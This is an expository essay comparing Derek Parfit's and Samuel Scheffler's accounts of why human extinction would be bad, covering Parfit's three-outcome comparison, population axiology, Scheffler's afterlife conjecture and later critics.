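# Samuel Scheffler and Derek Parfit on why human extinction would be bad

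## Parfit's comparison of peace, 99 per cent killed and 100 per cent killed

The moral philosophers Derek Parfit (1942–2017) and Samuel Scheffler agree that human extinction would be a disaster but disagree about why. Parfit, who spent his career at All Souls College, Oxford, held that most of the loss would be the happiness or achievements of people who would otherwise have lived after us. Scheffler, who teaches at New York University, argues that people alive now already love humanity and value things that only later generations can carry on, and that much of what they do would lose its point if nobody came after them. Parfit (1984) thanked Scheffler for comments on the draft of *Reasons and Persons*, the book that contains Parfit's argument about extinction, and Scheffler later wrote the editor's introduction to Parfit's *On What Matters*.

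An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse than others, and a population axiology also ranks outcomes that contain different numbers of people, or different people. Beneficence is the moral reason to make lives go better, no matter whose they are. Utilitarianism bases all of morality on beneficence and holds that we should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone equally. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that one can have an axiology without being a utilitarian, because things other than the goodness of outcomes may bear on what we ought to do. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This view conflicts with Parfit's argument because an empty planet has nobody on it to be worse off.

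### The three outcomes

The argument takes up less than two pages at the very end of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compares:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nobody disputes that peace is the best of the three outcomes and killing everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and 99 per cent killed is greater than the difference between 99 and 100 per cent killed. He thought most people would say it is, and psychologists have since tested that guess with surveys. He himself thought the second difference was "very much greater".

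His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history lasted a day, he wrote, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second (about 0.43 seconds, taking 5,000 years out of a billion). A war that left 1 per cent alive would interrupt that history, but one that killed everyone would end it near its start.

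Parfit then described two groups of people who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had called the destruction of mankind the greatest of conceivable crimes. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. For them extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements in these areas would have come in later centuries. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, non-religious ethics. He thought that very few atheists had ever made ethics their life's work, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since the 1960s. He therefore considered it the youngest of the sciences, with the most progress still to make.

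Someone can therefore accept Parfit's ranking even if they think that a billion extra contented people add nothing to the world. In other cases the two views disagree. A believer in ideal goods would prefer a small population that went on producing great science and just institutions to a vast, cheerful, stagnant one, while a utilitarian would prefer the larger population. The argument from ideal goods also depends on the prediction that the best is still to come, which is easier to believe about justice or physics than about string quartets.

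### The numbers, and what they take for granted

Parfit gave no absolute numbers of deaths. If the world population were 5 billion, a little more than when he wrote, the war in the second outcome would kill 4.95 billion people, and the war in the third would kill another 50 million. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the second outcome is 99 times the difference between the second and third.

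The comparison also includes the people who would live later. If a billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10^16 people will live (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2). This estimate is conservative because far more than a billion people are alive already and it excludes people living on other planets.

| | Peace | 99 per cent killed | 100 per cent killed |
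|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the war | 0 | 4.95 billion | 5 billion |
| Later lives, if the survivors recover | 10^16 | 10^16 | 0 |

The second gap is now about two million times the first.

The table includes a condition that Parfit left unstated, that the survivors recover. Suppose that peace would secure the long future and that the surviving 1 per cent have only some chance of rebuilding. The lower that chance, the larger the gap between peace and 99 per cent killed, and the smaller the gap between 99 and 100 per cent killed. At a chance of one half the gaps are about equal, and at 90 per cent the second is nine times the first. If the survivors were bound to die out, nearly all of the loss would already have happened at 99 per cent. Whether the second gap is "very much greater" therefore depends on what 50 million people could do after a nuclear war. It seems reasonable to assume they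 could recover. Although they would have to deal with fallout, by most estimates they would outnumber the people alive when farming began.

The other unstated premise is that future lives will be good on balance. If the average future life were worse than no life at all, the same 10^16 lives would count in favour of extinction. Parfit returned to this issue in his later books.

With numbers this large, tiny changes in probability matter too. One ten-millionth of 10^16 is a billion, so a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million (0.00001 per cent) would do as much good, in expectation, as one that makes a billion good lives possible for certain. This conclusion requires more than a ranking of three outcomes. It also assumes that the value of lives adds up without limit, and that we should multiply value by probability however small the probability gets. A utilitarian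 will usually accept both assumptions. Someone who believes in ideal goods can't do the same calculation, because nobody has a unit for moral progress.

### Can never existing be a loss?

The main objection is that the 10^16 people would never exist, so they would lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit's formula for the underlying thought, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If that is right, the bottom row of the table doesn't count. The gaps shrink back to 4.95 billion and 50 million deaths, and the ranking that Parfit attributed to most people is correct.

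Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a similar position from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. She considered four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two as reasons why extinction would be wrong.

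Parfit answers the person-affecting view with the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on exactly when people conceive, so almost any large decision changes who will exist later. In his last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit illustrated this with an imaginary woman, Clare. If Clare conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. Yet the first child could hardly complain, since its forty years would be well worth living and it could have had no other life. Conceiving now therefore seems worse, even though it is worse for nobody.

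The same thing happens with whole societies. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy over an expensive one, and the cheap policy warms the climate. Centuries later, the resulting floods and droughts kill very many people. Under the expensive policy those people would never have existed, because different couples would have had different children at different times. On the person-affecting view, the cheap policy has therefore made nothing worse. Parfit thought this plainly false, and most readers will find his judgment persuasive.

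It does less to establish that extinction would be bad, though, because Clare will have a child either way. Someone can hold that, if people are going to exist, it is better if they are the ones with better lives, and still see no loss in there being no people at all. Parfit recognised this, and separated choices that affect only who will exist from choices that affect how many people will exist, of which extinction is the extreme case. He said that choices of the second kind raise the hardest questions, and allowed that we may doubt whether the existence of extra people in itself makes things better.

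In 1984 Parfit had no replacement for the person-affecting view. Two pages before the three outcomes, he wrote that the problem called for a new theory of beneficence, which he had not found. Such a theory would have to avoid, among other things, the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. Adding up happiness leads to this conclusion, so Parfit could not simply endorse the utilitarian argument for his own ranking. He was worried enough about lacking a theory to suggest concealing the problem from the officials who decide on nuclear energy. He thought they would choose better if they went on believing, falsely, that a risky policy would be against the interests of the people it eventually killed.

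In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek trace Parfit's search over the following decades for the missing theory, which he called Theory X. For much of that time he thought the theory had to be impersonal, meaning that more well-being makes an outcome better even when it is better for no one, but by the end he had changed his mind. He submitted the 2017 paper on New Year's Day that year and died the next morning. The draft ends with the word "unfinished".

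Parfit gives a better test case than nuclear war. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children, and everyone chooses to do so. Human history ends when these long lives are over. Nobody has died early, so if this outcome is bad, it can only be because humanity has no future. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse than if humanity continued.

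To explain why, he borrowed the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea that coming into existence with a life worth living is good for a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. One objection is that a benefit has to leave you better off than you would have been. Parfit replied with a case in which Sam will either exist and suffer for fifty years or never exist. The first outcome is obviously worse, and it is bad for Sam, even though Sam would not otherwise have existed to be better off. If a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, Parfit argued, a life can also be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. He concluded that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited people, even when the people are different. On this principle, the thousand-year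 lives would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit all those who would have come later.

Parfit still had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and he did so by counting both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. A hundred billion people at a well-being level of 1 would have a hundred times the total well-being of a million people at level 1,000, but each would get a thousandth as much. Parfit thought the difference in what each person gets mattered more than the difference in the total. He admitted that more complicated arguments might still lead from his principle to the Repugnant Conclusion.

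Parfit also called it wrong, as well as bad, to ignore risks to humanity's future, but his argument for this in the paper is less developed. Many people believe that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone. Parfit granted that this belief has moral force, but said that morality includes doing good as well as avoiding complaints. He never returned to the matter, though he had promised to.

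In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) tried to complete the argument on contractualist grounds. Finneron-Burns had argued that people who never exist bear no burden, and so have no standpoint from which to reject a principle. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens, and that we should consider each person's standpoint in the outcome where they exist and are glad to. This raises the question of whether any everyday act would be permissible if everyone we might have conceived had a claim. They answer that such claims may weigh less than those of actual people, and concede that nothing they say could force a contractualist to accept their view.

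That discount would barely matter to a utilitarian, because dividing the weight of future lives by a thousand would still leave the second gap about two thousand times the first. A Scanlonian contractualist, however, considers only individuals' objections, one at a time, so 10^16 small claims do not add up to a large one. This disagreement about adding up claims seems deeper than the one about whether merely possible people have claims at all.

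Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, argues that McMahan's explanation of why extinction would be so bad is missing a step. McMahan uses a case of Jonathan Glover's in which everyone takes a pill that makes their lives go as well as possible but leaves them infertile. If that outcome is worse, he reasons, it must be because of the people who could have had good lives and never will. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they turn out to be actual, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she argues that the badness of extinction doesn't follow unless McMahan also shows that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in the way that an ordinary loss does. She proposes instead that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

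This neatly accounts for the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defines as the view that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. A miserable child's suffering counts against the world where it occurs because the child exists there, whereas a happy child's missing out doesn't count against a world where that child never exists. Roberts can resist Parfit's step from Sam to happy lives in the same way, by agreeing that existence is bad for Sam and good for other people but denying that a world is worse because those other people never exist in it.

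Her proposal has its own problems. McMahan imagines that we could settle a distant planet with very many people, most of them happy and a few wretched. If only the wretched lives count, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible, because each possible settler has excellent odds of a good life. But she still ranks the settled planet below the empty one. If we apply that ranking to the Earth and leave aside the interests of people already alive, any future that contains some miserable lives is worse than extinction, which many people will find harder to believe than anything in Parfit.

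In a passage Roberts quotes, McMahan says his own position is no easier to accept than the opposing one. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. A utilitarian could answer that 10^16 weak reasons add up to one enormous reason, while a couple deciding whether to have a third child face only a few. Roberts thinks this reasoning leads to fanaticism, which would sacrifice everyone's well-being for the slightest chance that the species survives for ever.

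### Whether the future will be worth having

All of this assumes that future lives will be good, a premise Parfit did not discuss in 1984. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that, judging by the parts of history he knew something about, he was "inclined to believe" that there had been more happiness than suffering, so that in hedonistic terms the past had been worth it. About the future, he said that our descendants might make it very good. Mogensen calls the discussion brief and inconclusive, and notes that "might" is much weaker than "will". Among the doubters he lists, David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May argues that the torment humans inflict on animals is a reason to take the desirability of extinction seriously. May's point applies directly to the arithmetic above, which counted only humans.

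Parfit answered such doubts mostly by appealing to time and power. He wrote that we live at "the hinge of history", a few dangerous centuries in which humanity could destroy itself and after which it could spread through the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2022) quotes Parfit's practical conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." MacAskill doubts that there is enough reason to think the present is the most important time in the history of civilization. Parfit's ranking of the three outcomes can hold even if MacAskill is right, because it depends on how much future there is to lose, not on when the danger is greatest.

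Parfit returned to the subject, more hopefully, at the end of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He wrote that life can be wonderful as well as terrible, and that people will have more and more power to make it good. If we are the only rational beings in the universe, he argued, it matters even more whether we have successors. Some of those successors might create worlds that would give everyone, including those who suffered most, reason to be glad that the universe exists, "though failing to justify past suffering". A classical utilitarian would not add that qualification, because in a sum of happiness later joy does make up for earlier pain.

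## Scheffler's argument that our own values depend on future people

In *The Afterlife*, two Tanner Lectures he gave at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) asked what would happen to the things people care about now if they learned that nobody would come after them. His argument doesn't require any estimate of how good the future will be. By "the afterlife" he meant the collective afterlife, in which other people go on living after one's own death. He doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, and he was writing mainly about people who don't either. The lectures appeared in 2013 in *Death and the Afterlife*, with a third lecture, comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and Scheffler's replies. Parfit called the book "truly wonderful and very important".

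### The asteroid

Suppose you know that you will live a normal life span, but that thirty days after your death a giant asteroid will destroy the earth. Scheffler thought few people would be indifferent to this just because they wouldn't be there to see it. If he is right, things other than our own experiences matter to us. Our distress at the news would itself be an experience, but we would feel it only because the collision mattered to us.

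He also thought that most of us would be dismayed by the end of the earth without first weighing its good and bad consequences. It would end all love, creativity and happiness, but also all torture, oppression and pain, and it isn't immediately obvious which outweighs the other. Scheffler inferred that we care about more than getting the best consequences, whatever they may be.

Scheffler differs here from Parfit, who ranked the three outcomes of peace and nuclear war by how much happiness or achievement each would allow. In a footnote, Scheffler considers two consequentialist explanations of our dismay. We may quickly conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the bad consequences outweigh the good. Or we may accept a theory of value on which human existence is so valuable in itself that any outcome with people in it is better than every outcome without them. He says that he doesn't find these claims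 very plausible but won't argue against them, because he aims to offer a different account of why human survival matters so much to us, so the lectures don't refute Parfit's explanation.

In any case, we can't infer much from our not doing the sum. Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that people may simply assume that life will be good on balance, though Parfit himself was hesitant about this. Someone who sees a bridge collapse is horrified before counting the casualties, but the casualties may still be what makes the collapse horrible.

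Timmerman also describes a case in which the only thing to regret is a loss to the world. In it, we have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will appear on another planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then we discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they appear. Nobody on earth is worse off, but Timmerman thinks we ought to feel some sorrow, because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. If so, the kind of loss Parfit describes gives us a reason to lament extinction whether or not Scheffler is right about our projects.

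Scheffler explains our dismay with his account of valuing. To value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be open to emotions that depend on how it fares, to regard those emotions as fitting, and to see reasons to act on its behalf. You can believe that chess is valuable without valuing it, in which case you will feel nothing when your local club closes. A person who values chess will be sad, will think the sadness fitting, and may look for another place to play. Valuing a thing therefore nearly always involves wanting it to last, and Scheffler calls this side of valuing conservative, though not in the political sense. Because we die, we make wills and join traditions to preserve what we value beyond our own lifetimes. The asteroid would kill the heirs and end the traditions.

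### A world without births

The asteroid also kills whichever of your children and friends have outlived you, and horror at their deaths could hide any other reaction. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no one has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years. Everybody can live out a normal life, and the only identifiable people we could be upset for are those already alive. Parfit's case of people who live for a thousand years and have no children has much the same structure. Parfit used it to isolate what the people who never exist would miss, whereas Scheffler wanted to know what would happen to those who remain.

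James imagines suicide, apathy and a "universal negativism". Her characters lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the government opens pornography shops because even sex has lost its appeal. Scheffler gives her guesses no special authority, but he takes from them a more modest assumption, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. The conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, no longer see reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. These losses correspond to the beliefs, reasons and emotions in his account of valuing. He finds the conjecture plausible, hopes his audience will too, and then stipulates that it is true.

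His main example is cancer research. A cure may take longer to find than humanity has left, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Much other science, political activism and building work faces at least one of these problems. Novelists and scholars would lose their later readers. People who keep up a tradition, or work to help a nation flourish, would know that it was about to die out.

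Scheffler is less sure about music, food and sex. But he suggests that we think of such pleasures as parts of a good life, and that we may think of a life as having a place in a chain of generations. If so, we can't assume that an excellent meal or *The Catcher in the Rye* would offer the last people the same rewards it offers us.

Scheffler accepts that nobody pursues a goal they know they can't reach, which might suggest that the case of cancer research teaches us nothing new. But he finds it remarkable that the end of humanity would discourage researchers when their own deaths don't. They work cheerfully towards a cure that they expect to arrive after they are dead.

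Scheffler allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance, although friends usually share outside interests and might lose many of them. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board would still matter only within the game. But he wonders whether people would still enjoy games as a rest from serious pursuits when so few of those pursuits were left.

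The political thinker Hans Morgenthau made a similar argument in 1961, during the Cold War. According to Altshuler's *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020), Morgenthau held that people try to outlast death by leaving their works to an unbroken chain of successors. Nuclear war would break that chain, and he thought this would deprive individual lives of much of their meaning.

### What depends on the future

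Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife. Each covers many things, though not everything:

- **The attitudinal dependency thesis:** things matter to us only if we are confident that others will live on after us.
- **The evaluative dependency thesis:** things are actually valuable only if others will live on after us.
- **The justificatory dependency thesis:** we are justified in attaching importance to things only if others will live on after us.

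Suppose an all-powerful being could either make the last generation fertile again or give them a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity will continue. Either would restore their confidence in humanity's future, and with it their interest in their work. Scheffler expects us to think the drug a poor substitute, because people who took it would be mistaken to care about their work as they did. If we react this way, we accept the evaluative and justificatory theses as well as the attitudinal one.

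The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, because it predicts what people would believe and feel. It indirectly suggests that we accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, but we could be wrong to accept them. The last generation might become discouraged about activities that were still as valuable as ever. Scheffler finds it hard to believe that cancer research would be as valuable as ever. He is less certain about a historian who gives up a planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or may have discovered that the value of the work always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

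### Dying sooner or outliving humanity

Everyone alive today will be dead before very long, but we don't treat this as a catastrophe. In the infertile world, people die at the same ages as they would have anyway. The only difference is that nobody new is born, and people regard this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that our egoism has limits we rarely notice. In certain respects, he says, it matters more to us that people we don't know come into existence than that we and those we love survive.

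Scheffler considers two less flattering explanations. The first is that the characters in the novel are reacting to a shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to go on, whereas we have always known that we will die. He thinks that a generation raised knowing it was the last would probably lack confidence from the outset. The second is that the characters fear having nobody to look after them in old age. He answers that a supply of robot carers would hardly reconcile people to extinction.

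Scheffler means that we depend on future generations more than on our own survival, because we can face our own deaths and still find our activities worthwhile. He isn't claiming that we usually work harder for future generations than for ourselves. At about this point he cites, in a footnote, two pages on personal survival from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (281–282). Philosophers such as Parfit had argued that, if we understood what personal survival consists in, our own survival might come to matter less to us and other people's more. Scheffler claims that our own already matters less to us than we suppose. He mentions Parfit elsewhere in the two lectures only in a list of people he thanks for comments, and he doesn't cite the argument about extinction at the end of *Reasons and Persons* in either lecture.

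Scheffler then offers a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only human on earth. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. But he admits that this is not evidence of great altruism, since he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone. He thinks almost nothing would matter in a world without other people.

Kolodny suggested a version without the loneliness. You can either die sooner and have humanity carry on, or live to old age and have humanity die out when you do. Scheffler gives this case in a footnote and doesn't say what he would choose. Kolodny's version is a better test of how much people care about humanity's survival after their own deaths, because they can't pick the shorter life merely to avoid being alone.

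### Hiller's missing comparison

Our reactions to the infertile world may not support any ranking of our own survival against that of future people. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that Scheffler's reasoning is fallacious because it leaves out a case. Scheffler compares the actual world, where we die and others follow us, with a world where we die and nobody does. We also need to consider a world in which the people now alive live on for as long as we expect humanity to last, but nobody new is born. Hiller's made-up values for the other possibilities show why:

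| | New generations | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| People now alive die at the usual age | 10,000 | 100 |

Giving up our own indefinite survival seems to lower the value by 1,000, and then losing future generations lowers it by another 9,900. But these differences measure what each is worth only if the two values add up. Hiller compares a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples does little harm if the oranges are left, but then losing the oranges is fatal. It doesn't follow that the oranges are worth more, because if the oranges went first, losing the apples would be just as fatal. To compare the two values, we need the number in the empty cell. If it is above 10,000, our own indefinite survival matters more to us than future generations do, and Hiller suspects that many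 people would put it there.

Scheffler's third lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, contains one possible answer. He argues that personal immortality would also undermine our confidence in our values, which suggests a low number for the empty cell. Hiller sets this argument aside because living for an indefinitely long time is different from living for ever. He is right, but the difference may not help his case much. Scheffler objects to immortality because we understand a life as having a beginning, a middle and an end, and a life of several million years would strain that understanding too.

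A better answer is to drop the ranking and keep the claim that our values depend on future people. People who know they will die still find their work worth doing, but if the afterlife conjecture is true, they would lose confidence in much of it without anyone to come after them. This holds whatever number goes in the empty cell. Hiller replies to a similar defence by suggesting that we may care about others, and about belonging to something larger, only because we know our own lives are short. Even if so, explaining a concern doesn't make it unreal. Scheffler makes the same point about parental love, which is still love if evolution explains why we feel it. He needs more evidence for the bolder claim that the existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Kolodny's case, in which people are asked to trade years of their own lives for humanity's future, could provide some.

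### What would be left for the last generation

In her comment in the book, Susan Wolf challenges Scheffler on how people ought to react. She agrees that the news would be disorienting, but sees no good reason for people not to eventually "snap out of it" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Both philosophers discuss the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. Wolf thinks he would still have reason to do the homework, because there would be time to learn, make beautiful things and help other people.

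Wolf can therefore accept that people would lose confidence for a while but deny that this loss would be justified. Scheffler's lectures leave some room for her view. He expects friendship and the relief of pain to go on mattering, and he finds some appeal in the idea that intellectual work would keep its value, though he won't say the same of the search for a cure for cancer. Altshuler thinks that Scheffler and his critics often disagree mainly about how many projects would keep their value and how much value those projects would keep.

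Timmerman thinks the answer is a great many. He grants that cancer research would lose most of its point, but doubts that the same is true of work done for people who already exist. He imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers have banned photographs. While carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to consider it less worthwhile. Scheffler could answer that she is also carrying on the tradition of sculpture, which will now die out. That may be true of many sculptors, but it is a strained account of Alice, who never expected this piece to influence anyone beyond the guests.

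Timmerman's larger claim is that most people could make up for whatever they lost. A young cancer researcher who hears the news could take up other projects, and her life might still have as much value as she had expected. Most jobs already serve people who exist. There would be more work for therapists, and no need to save oil or water for later generations. Most importantly, he argues, someone with even a moderate disposable income could save hundreds of lives by giving to the right charities, since by his figures more than a billion people live in extreme poverty. By contrast, someone equally good will usually replace a researcher who quits. He limits the claim to a world where society does not collapse and most people have many years left to live.

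According to Timmerman, Scheffler doubts that people would take up comparable projects, but this only partly answers Timmerman, who is asking what they could and should do. Scheffler's stronger reply is his suggestion that we don't know what a good life would consist of without a human future. This applies both to the researcher and to the people she saves. A child rescued at five would grow up with almost nobody younger, and might grow old with hardly anyone else alive. Timmerman accepts that worthwhile projects would become scarcer as the population shrank, so his argument is most convincing for people who are middle-aged when the news comes and least convincing for the youngest.

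Timmerman agrees that regret would still be appropriate even with full compensation. He describes a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they can go. They have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that the reason to care so much about humanity's future lies in our attachment to it rather than in what we contribute to it. Timmerman's researcher can replace one contribution with another, but if she is attached to humanity itself, her new work won't replace what she is about to lose.

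## Scheffler's case against starting from beneficence

Scheffler put attachment to humanity at the centre of his 2015 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, which he developed into a short book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). In his summary for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2015 Lectures* page, he says that most philosophers who write about future people imply that beneficence is our main reason to care about them. He wanted to find reasons that don't depend on beneficence.

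Parfit did much to shape the approach that Scheffler rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits Parfit with defining the problems of how we should relate to future people. In the book's fourth chapter, *Attachment and Axiology*, Scheffler says that philosophers first look for a population axiology and then use it to work out a principle of beneficence, which would tell us what we should do about future populations.

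### Two complaints about population axiology

Scheffler first complains that the people looking for a population axiology haven't agreed on one. Much of the trouble comes from the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Ranking populations by average instead of total well-being avoids this conclusion, but implies that adding a million happy people to a slightly happier population would make the world worse. Philosophers have since proved that no axiology can satisfy all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks very hard to reject.

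In 2016, Parfit published one possible way out, arguing that some comparisons of value are imprecise. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains the idea with Parfit's example of Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Parfit hoped that this kind of imprecision would block the step-by-step arguments that lead from a flourishing population to a vast, drab one.

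Scheffler's second complaint would remain even if everybody agreed on a theory. In the last lecture he asked, "what claim is the preferred axiology supposed to have on our motives?" We might accept that one future is better than another without caring which comes about.

The first complaint does little to undermine Parfit's ranking of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. People with different theories of value can disagree about vast, drab populations and still agree that a flourishing humanity is better than none. The second complaint is more serious if Parfit wanted to explain why people do care about extinction, though he could reply that a theory of what is good doesn't have to explain that.

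Scheffler also thinks that appealing to beneficence misdescribes what we care about. He says we want the chain of generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish, which is more specific than wanting future people to have high welfare. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, quotes his explanation that we don't think of future people as "an unstructured group". We think of them as part of a succession of generations, each producing the next, that has already produced us.

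Scheffler directs these criticisms at a whole literature. The book's bibliography lists *Reasons and Persons*, *On What Matters* and the 2016 article on the Repugnant Conclusion, but no passage in it about Parfit's three outcomes has been found. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, don't mention one, and neither does the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves in her review, *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?* Meijers and Wolters complain that the book hardly engages with earlier work on its central question.

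### Four kinds of reason

In place of beneficence, Scheffler offers reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

Reasons of interest follow from Scheffler's earlier argument that our own values depend on future people. If much of what we do would lose its value without them, we have an interest in their existence. One of his examples of such an activity is making bridges safer in earthquakes, since the earthquake may not come for a century. He also thinks that many of us want to take part in something larger than ourselves. A philosopher, for example, doesn't want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary", in a phrase that Greaves quotes.

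Love of humanity makes us dread its destruction, much as we dread harm to a person we love. Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who admitted to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for humanity having a long future. Bennett thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" didn't continue.

Reasons of valuation concern everything else that would disappear with us, including beautiful singing, close friendships and hilarious jokes. Valuing singing partly means wanting it to last, and it can't last without singers. Meijers and Wolters report Scheffler's slogan as "the future of humanity is the future of value".

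Reciprocity is the surprising reason of the four, because later people can't do anything for us. Scheffler replies that we and they still depend on each other. They depend on us for the world they will inherit, and we depend on them because our activities would be worth less, and we would be deeply distressed, if they were never going to exist. The engineer gives later travellers a safe crossing, and the work has a point because they will use it. Scheffler thinks this is similar enough to ordinary mutual help to move anyone who cares about reciprocity. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see how this gives us a non-moral reason, since people who return favours are probably responding in part to a moral one. Reciprocity looks like the weakest of the four reasons, because the travellers never choose to do the engineer a favour.

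The four reasons overlap, as Scheffler acknowledges. Greaves sees reciprocity as an addition to interest, and love as a special case of valuation. Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is fundamental, because we would be unlikely to take up projects that outlast us if we didn't already care what happened afterwards.

Crocker accepts Scheffler's reasons but doubts that they are really about human generations. Suppose aliens kidnap the population of Calgary and raise its descendants with no knowledge of human culture. Love of our species might still give us a reason to care about them, but he thinks the other three reasons would be gone. Now suppose that different aliens crash-land among the last ageing humans in *The Children of Men* and soon take up human culture, even debating whether Hamlet was mad. The humans might still regret their extinction, but much less than if their culture were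 dying too. Scheffler rejects a purely biological idea of our successors and gives no importance to anybody's own line of descent. Still, Crocker's cases suggest that heirs who aren't human could satisfy the reasons of interest and valuation.

### Attachment to what already exists

Scheffler argues that all four reasons come from a conservative disposition, an idea he adapted from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen imagined two ways of improving on what we have. We could add something worth 5 units of value without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Both options raise the total by 5, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between them. Cohen thought that every sane person has some bias against the second, because it destroys a particular valuable thing.

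Cohen explained this bias by the value of particular things, whereas Scheffler explains it by what it is for someone to value a thing. If an antique rug has been in your family for generations, you have reasons to look after it that you don't have for equally fine rugs. An attachment like this requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed. You can look forward to having children, but you can't be attached to a child you haven't conceived in the way you are to a child you already have. The same goes for friendships you haven't formed and novels that nobody has written.

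This seems to rule out caring about future people, and Scheffler admits that his view sounds paradoxical. He answers that many of the things we are attached to exist now but can last only through future people. Someone who loves the Welsh language has a reason to want children born in the next century to speak it, and the same reasoning applies to humanity itself. Human beings have always experimented and invented, so someone who wants humanity to continue wants the experiments to continue, rather than for humanity to stay as it is. Scheffler allows that stronger reasons can outweigh the reasons to preserve what we value.

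This kind of concern extends to unborn individuals only indirectly. Love of Welsh is a reason to want there to be Welsh speakers, but not in itself a reason to want each of them to be happy. Scheffler partly makes up for this by saying that we want humanity to flourish as well as survive. In Parfit's last paper, by contrast, the benefit to each future person counts directly.

### Neutrality between people and between times

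Scheffler thinks the search for a principle of beneficence takes two kinds of neutrality for granted, and he rejects both as defaults. Neutrality between people makes equal concern for everyone's welfare the default, so that special concern for a friend needs a justification. Temporal neutrality likewise makes equal concern about what happens at different times the default. Parfit's comparison of outcomes is neutral in both ways, since a stranger's good life half a million years from now counts as much as a friend's good life today.

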